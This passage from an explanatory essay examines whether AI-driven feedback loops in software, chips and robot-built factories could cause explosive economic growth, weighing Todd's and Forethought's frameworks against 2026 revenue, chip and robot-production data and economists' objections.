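| Explosion | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute | Who would hold power |
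|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude | Owners of AI chips and algorithms, probably in the US, perhaps a single company |
| AI-technology | about 75% | about 18 | The same owners, with influence for chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Full-stack | about 90% | about 23, or 32 with all of the sun's energy | Many companies and countries, including China and the Gulf states |

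The percentages apply after AI has taken over all the relevant work, and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The authors call them very rough. For software, they rely on the same wide range for r that Davidson and Houlden later used in their simulations. They give the chip technology loop on its own about 65% and the chip production loop about 80%.

The odds of acceleration rise as the loops combine, because gains in software and chips multiply. Suppose that doubling the AI research workforce brought 0.6 doublings in software efficiency and 0.6 in chip performance. Neither loop would accelerate alone, but the two together would, because effective compute would rise by 1.2 doublings.

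Estimates of the room for growth are also guesswork, especially for software. Chip technology might improve by about two orders of magnitude with today's methods, and by six if it approached a physical limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. Chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth. If capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have recently, software could add about four more jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, chip technology about two, and chip production two to five.

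Forethought finds three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, the feedback loops in software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress by themselves, and a full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and accelerates slowly. In the bumpy scenario, a software explosion improves software by about three orders of magnitude and then fades, and the slower loops take over later. In the rapid scenario, software improves by six or more orders of magnitude, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in chipmaking before progress noticeably slows. Todd's slower camp expects something close to the gradual scenario, and his faster camp expects something close to the rapid one.

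### How the two schemes differ

Forethought lists the inputs to AI development and asks which of them AI could produce. Todd instead traces the flow of money. His chip loop combines Forethought's two chip loops and links them through revenue. He describes separate loops for the wider economy.

The choice affects when the loop begins. In Forethought's scheme, the chip technology loop is complete only when AI does the research. Todd's loop can run while people still design the chips and build the factories, as long as AI revenue funds their work, so he can say that it seems to be happening already. Some automation of chip research has begun too. Google has used a machine-learning system called AlphaChip to arrange components on several generations of its AI chips, and in 2025 it reported that another system, AlphaEvolve, had simplified a circuit for a future chip. Both systems helped with particular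 steps and are far from doing all the research at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

Todd's version has the advantage of including customer demand, which Forethought's loops leave out. If nobody wants the extra AI, better chips won't bring in the revenue needed to develop their successors. But combining the chip loops hides differences in timing. Factories can often start making a new Nvidia design without delay, whereas an improvement to ASML's machines has no effect until someone builds and installs the new machines.

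Forethought calls its choice of three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary". One could separate fine-tuning from full training, or chip design from research into materials. Besiroglu, whose work with Erdil is the basis of Todd's case for increasing returns, would go further and drop the idea of an intelligence explosion. He told Patel that using the term was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", since many other things changed too. Todd's economy and productivity loops partly address this objection.

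### Revenue and chips in 2026

AI revenue grew faster in 2026 than Todd's figures suggested. You and Bye found that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic roughly tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion a year by August 2026. The latest rise equals about 7.5-fold growth over a full year, though growth may have slowed after the first quarter. Some of the revenue clearly went on chips. Anthropic took in over $11.5 billion in the second quarter (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*), and Epoch AI cited reports that it would spend about $6 billion on computing power in those three months.

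Chip production did not speed up to match. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This is faster than Todd's "roughly every year", but slower than in 2023, when Epoch AI put growth at about sixfold. An accelerating chip loop should eventually push the rate up, but factories take so long to build that it may be too early to see this. Raw computing power also misses some of the improvement. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, thanks to better memory and faster communication between chips.

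Because chips were in short supply, some of the extra revenue went toward paying higher prices for the same chips. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* page.

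AI revenue does not yet pay for most of the chips, either. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, about five times the revenue of the generative AI market. The big cloud companies covered much of the rest with money from their other businesses, and lenders supplied more. By June, the cloud companies' investment was on course to exceed their operating cash flow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found nearly $50 billion of debt financing a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped.

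Borrowing lets companies buy chips before they have the revenue to pay for them, because investors expect AI to make the chips profitable. It also means that investment could fall quickly if revenue disappoints, for example because of price competition. TNW's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI cut prices on two of its latest models after business customers moved some tasks to cheaper Chinese ones, and that its loss grew faster than its revenue. Todd expects the leading companies to keep charging more than their rivals as long as progress stays fast, because their models will remain clearly better. Anthropic's first profit, in the same quarter, fits that view.

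Extra AI could also become less valuable as companies automate the most profitable tasks first. Todd thinks this has had little effect so far because AI is a small part of the economy, and in April Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record investment was not buying enough computing power to meet demand. But AI revenue can't keep tripling every year for long in an otherwise normal economy. At that rate, You and Bye calculate, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years.

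Electricity could become a limit at around the same time. Todd notes that AI data centres use about 1% of the world's electricity. If that doubled every year, the increase in the eighth year alone would exceed the world's current electricity generation. More efficient chips would delay this, but not by much at recent rates of improvement, since OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025 while its computing power quadrupled.

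The leading companies can outgrow the chip industry for a few more years. OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling their computing power only if total investment in AI more than doubled every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to make the whole economy grow much faster.

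## The economy loop: robots that build robots

The chip loop can't grow faster than the rest of the economy forever, but the economy loop could speed up the growth of the whole economy. Todd writes in the 80,000 Hours article that without robots, the intelligence explosion would fizzle out once extra thinking stopped being useful. If everyone already had the equivalent of 100 PhDs checking every small decision, another AI chip would earn less than it cost to make.

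### Why more machines are not enough today

Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories produce about twice as much. But at present, people can reinvest output in tools and factories, not in workers. If capital's share of income is one third, output in a standard formula is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour. Doubling capital alone then raises output by about 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26), and raising it another 26% takes twice as much new capital as the first rise did.

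For most of history, extra output created extra workers, because more food could support more people. Todd puts economic growth at almost nothing before agriculture, perhaps 0.1% a year after it, and over 1% a year during the Industrial Revolution. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, an earlier report by Tom Davidson, explains why the acceleration stopped. In the late 19th century, birth rates fell as countries grew richer, so more output no longer led to more workers, but robots could restore that link.

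Suppose, for illustration, that a robot and its equipment cost $60,000 and produce $60,000 worth of goods a year. Each year the owners reinvest 40% of that output, or $24,000, while 10% of the robots and equipment, worth $6,000, wears out. The stock of robots and equipment grows by $18,000 for every $60,000, so output grows 30% a year and doubles about every 2.6 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5% growth. If the robot and its equipment cost twice as much, or the owners reinvested half as much, output would grow only 10% a year.

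### Where the figure of 30% comes from

Todd says that if a general-purpose robot cost less than $10,000, a standard growth model would predict growth of 30% a year. He cites *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review of the arguments by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023). They defined explosive growth as 30% a year or more, then asked how cheap AI workers would have to be to produce it.

Their model holds technology constant and gives labour 70% of income. Using figures for the US workforce and capital stock, they found that growth exceeds 30% if an AI worker costs no more than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of output that people save and invest. Their best guess for the cost of an AI worker, based on the computing power of the human brain, was $15,000. A higher estimate of the brain's computing power would make it $150,000. The other rows in this table apply their formula to other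 costs.

| Cost of one AI worker | Saving rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|
| $10,000, Todd's robot | 15% |
| $15,000, computing at the best guess | 20% |
| $25,000, the same computing plus a $10,000 robot | 29% |
| $100,000, roughly an industrial welding robot | 75% |
| $150,000, computing at the high estimate | 100% |

Western countries have often saved 20% of their output, and some East Asian countries have saved much more. But the formula covers computing and electricity, and Erdil and Besiroglu say they left out the cost of robots, so Todd's $10,000 robot is his own reading of their result. They also ignored wear. If AI workers and equipment wore out at 30% a year, the saving rate would have to double to about 40%. However, the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, which would lower the required rate. If AI can do most or all jobs, they give explosive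 growth this century about a 50% chance.

### The productivity loop

With constant returns, doubling the robots and factories doubles output, so r is exactly 1 and growth can be very fast without accelerating. The productivity loop raises r above 1 because the growing population of AI workers also does research.

Erdil and Besiroglu use Bloom and colleagues' estimate that each doubling of research yields roughly 0.32 doublings of productivity across the US economy. Doubling robots and factories already doubles output, so adding this gain raises r to 1.32. If the first doubling of output took 2.6 years, the next three would take about 2.1, 1.7 and 1.4 years. Even if shortages of land or energy reduced the return to physical inputs, the loop would accelerate as long as doubling those inputs yielded more than 0.68 doublings of output.

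MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of a century of technological progress in under ten years describes how strong this loop might become. The same research returns provide a rough check on that estimate. Suppose that productivity grows 1% a year today and research effort suddenly rises 55-fold, as in the second year of Todd's example. Productivity would rise about 2.5-fold in ten years, compared with 2.7-fold in a century at the old rate. But this assumes that 55 times as many researchers initially make discoveries 55 times as fast. If duplicated work and scarce laboratories meant they were only about seven times as fast, the decade would bring about half a century of progress.

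### How quickly could factories make the robots?

In January 2025, Todd estimated the cost of robots in *How quickly could robots scale up?* Humanoid robots cost about $100,000 each, and manufacturers made perhaps 10,000 a year. If costs fell 20% each time production doubled, ten doublings would cut the price to about $10,000. A robot that worked day and night for three years would then cost about 40 cents an hour, or about 80 cents with maintenance. Todd expected the AI that controls the robot to add up to $10 an hour at first, but he expected this cost to become negligible within six years.

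He then considered converting car factories to make robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms in total. At 80 kilograms per robot, and with half the capacity lost in the conversion, those factories could make about 1 billion robots a year. Todd thought they might reach this rate in under five years but could take much longer. Without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to 1 billion would take 17 years even if production doubled every year.

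Commenters questioned the estimate's comparison by weight, because a humanoid has more motors and joints than a car. Todd accepted that this might halve the output, but said he meant his figures to be right only to within a factor of ten. Another commenter compared three years of constant work to driving a car a million miles, and guessed that repairs would cost more than twice the purchase price. Even then, a $10,000 robot would cost only about $1.20 an hour to own and repair.

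Denain and Rivière (2026) examined production in much more detail for Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They do not trust this trend, because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Most parts are plentiful. The main exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world output would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year.

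They then imagined that demand for robots soared at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, factories could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year, and 5–10 million looks plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. If production reached 5–10 million and then grew 2.8-fold a year, as US fighter plane production did in the Second World War, it would be about 40–80 million five years after demand took off, far below Todd's billion. His price estimate holds up better, since production would double nine or ten times in growing from 10,000 robots a year to 5–10 million.

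Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots building other robots. Their figures therefore describe how the economy loop might start, and they expect production to speed up once many capable robots are working.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI and robots could become capable enough to keep expanding without human help. Todd's loop needs less than that to start. Cotra thinks this independence is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median is 50 years. He sees obstacles in the human hand's sense of touch, the cost of repairs, and the unwritten knowledge of people who run chip factories. Cotra replies that robots mainly lack good enough "brains", and that companies will have strong reasons to train AI on valuable factory work.

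### From human workers to self-copying factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its authors call a rough research note, describes three stages:

- AI directs human workers, for example through cameras and earpieces. Better workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs together raise physical output about tenfold.
- Robots replace the human workers, and automated factories build more robots and factories. The number of robots first doubles in about a year, though the note also gives a looser estimate of a few years.
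- Very small machines build almost anything that physics allows. Doublings might eventually take days or weeks, as they do for fruit flies.

The estimate of about a year comes partly from US manufacturing, whose yearly output is worth about half as much as its buildings and machines. At that rate, factories that devoted all their output to building more factories would double in two years, and good AI management might shorten this. In the example above, reinvesting everything would raise growth from 30% to 90% a year, which also gives a doubling time of about a year. Much of the gap between the two estimates therefore comes from how much people choose to consume.

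Forethought expects energy to run out before raw materials do. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth, and 5% of that could power 100 trillion robots that each used 100 watts, about as much as a human body. If each robot used 300 watts, Todd's figure for Tesla's humanoid, the total would fall to about 33 trillion. Neither total accounts for the energy that the robots' factories would use. But even 1% of the lower total would be about 40 robots per person, so the energy limit would not stop the loop early on.

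### GATE, a model of the whole economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how automation and growth would affect each other. Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and algorithms. The extra effective compute can run more digital workers and lets AI do more kinds of work. The digital workers produce output alongside people, machines and natural resources, and some of that output is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest so that people can consume as much as possible over time.

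Todd reports a simulation with default settings that starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks. Within five years, output has doubled and is growing 20% a year. After fifteen years, output is 30 times larger, there are 500 billion AI workers, and growth has reached 50% a year.

The model's creators advise against treating such results as precise predictions. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) call the default growth rate of 23% for 2027 "far too aggressive to be plausible". When they added to the model cautious investors, companies that capture only part of the value of their research, and workers who could not change jobs, growth was still 12% by the time AI could do 40% of tasks. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, found some of its cost assumptions controversial but valued having something definite to argue about.

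GATE's biggest problem as a model of the economy loop is that it has no robots. It assumes that AI without a body can replace people in every job, so it leaves out the factories, gears and repairs that would slow the loop down. According to the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), the model also omits technological progress outside AI, which removes most of the productivity loop and could make predicted growth too slow. These errors work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think they cancel out. GATE gives more support to the claim that partial automation can matter a great deal than to Todd's timetable of 5 to 20 years.

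### Bottlenecks and the last human tasks

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he writes that computers can invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert. Growth accelerates only after automation removes the vast majority of these weak links.

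Erdil and Besiroglu use a formula that shows how much depends on the last tasks to be automated. It assumes that machines can do unlimited amounts of any automated task and that people move to the remaining tasks. Its elasticity of substitution is between tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Output multiplied by, if elasticity is 0.5 | If elasticity is 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.8 |
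| 75% | 16 | 8 |
| 90% | 100 | 32 |

Weak links delay most of the gains, as Jones says, but very large gains are possible before automation is complete. The economy's growth rate depends on how long it takes to move down the table. A 100-fold rise over 20 years is growth of about 26% a year, and over 80 years it is about 6%.

Jones and Tonetti's results in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) vary widely with their assumptions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites results that include output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100. But in their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026)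 describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

### Low estimates, slow adoption and cautious investors

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, estimates that AI will raise US productivity by only 0.71% in total over ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) explains that he expects AI to affect only about 5% of output. He thinks it will do well at tasks with clear measures of success and struggle with ones like diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers. Anton Korinek, whose scenarios include growth of up to 18% a year, replies that tasks vary gradually in difficulty and that AI keeps becoming able to do harder ones. Acemoglu's forecast assumes AI will remain limited, so it doesn't contradict Todd's claim about what would follow if AI and robots could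 do nearly everything.

Laws and habits could slow adoption even if the robots worked well. Electrification took about 40 years and computerisation about 20. A hospital adopting robots would also have to deal with regulators, insurers and liability for mistakes. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation could delay growth but doubt that it could do so for decades. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country, but smugglers defeated the ban. Those machines went to places that wanted them, so the example is weaker evidence about countries whose own voters oppose robots.

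Todd acknowledges that investors in financial markets don't seem to expect a growth boom. If they did, they would probably demand higher interest rates and put far more money into AI. GATE's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, many times what companies actually spent. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may fear regulation or taxes, doubt that robots will work, or copy one another. They also admit that investors may see something the model gets wrong. Market prices are good evidence that investors don't expect a boom soon, but they don't show whether investors doubt that robots will work or that growth would follow if they did.

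### Who would buy the output?

If robots took everyone's jobs, people might have no wages to spend. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) uses a formal model to examine this danger during rapid AI adoption. Todd argues that wages would boom at first, because the jobs AI couldn't yet do would become more valuable. More than half of Americans also have a net worth above $100,000, and he says they would quickly become multimillionaires. Governments already tax about 25% of GDP and redistribute most of it.

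This reply works better for total spending than for individual people. Someone with $100,000 needs a 20-fold gain to reach $2 million. GATE's 30-fold rise in output could provide that within fifteen years, but only if the person's house or pension grew in value as fast as the robot companies. Nearly half of Americans have less than $100,000, and many people elsewhere would depend on governments that own or tax few robots. The economy could still grow quickly while many people lost their incomes, because the economy loop uses much of its output to build more factories, and this investment can keep factories busy even when consumers are poor.

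### Do the objections deny that the robots are possible?

Todd says that most arguments against explosive growth are really arguments that sufficiently autonomous robots won't exist. This description fits Acemoglu's estimate, and it partly fits the argument about weak links, which loses its force if robots can do every task. It doesn't fit the objections about regulation or demand. Only two of the nine objections that Erdil and Besiroglu discuss, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI reliable, mainly concern whether AI could do the work. The others include scarce land and energy, and customers' preference for human service. Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of the nine unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

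The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists to imagine that by 2030 AI matched highly competent chief executives, and robots could do housework faster and more reliably than people and perform all the tasks in autonomous factories. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. Even if it came true, their median forecast for US growth was 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). They expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025. The experts disagreed mainly because they held different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy.

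These economists assumed the robots would exist and still did not predict explosive growth, so Todd's description of his critics is too broad. But their forecasts don't show that he is wrong about the growth. In the scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks, but the remaining tasks could be weak links that limit growth. And if factories can run and copy themselves, growth of 3.5% implies a very strong constraint elsewhere, which the forecast alone doesn't identify.

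### Growth and jobs in 2026

As Todd had predicted, AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that US investment in computing equipment had risen to about $400 billion a year, nearly three times its 2023 level. Official statistics missed most of the value that Nvidia creates by designing chips that other companies make and sell abroad. Counting it would have added about 0.3 percentage points to US growth over the previous year, raising the survey's 2.4% baseline for 2025 to only about 2.7%.

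In May, AI Frontiers judged that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics. Fewer than 10% of firms in most US sectors had adopted AI, pay gaps between occupations had not narrowed, and patents per researcher had not clearly jumped. These findings count against large effects from the AI of early 2026, but they can't be used to test the economy loop, which needs large numbers of robots that do useful work. Manufacturers made 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and most of them could do very little.
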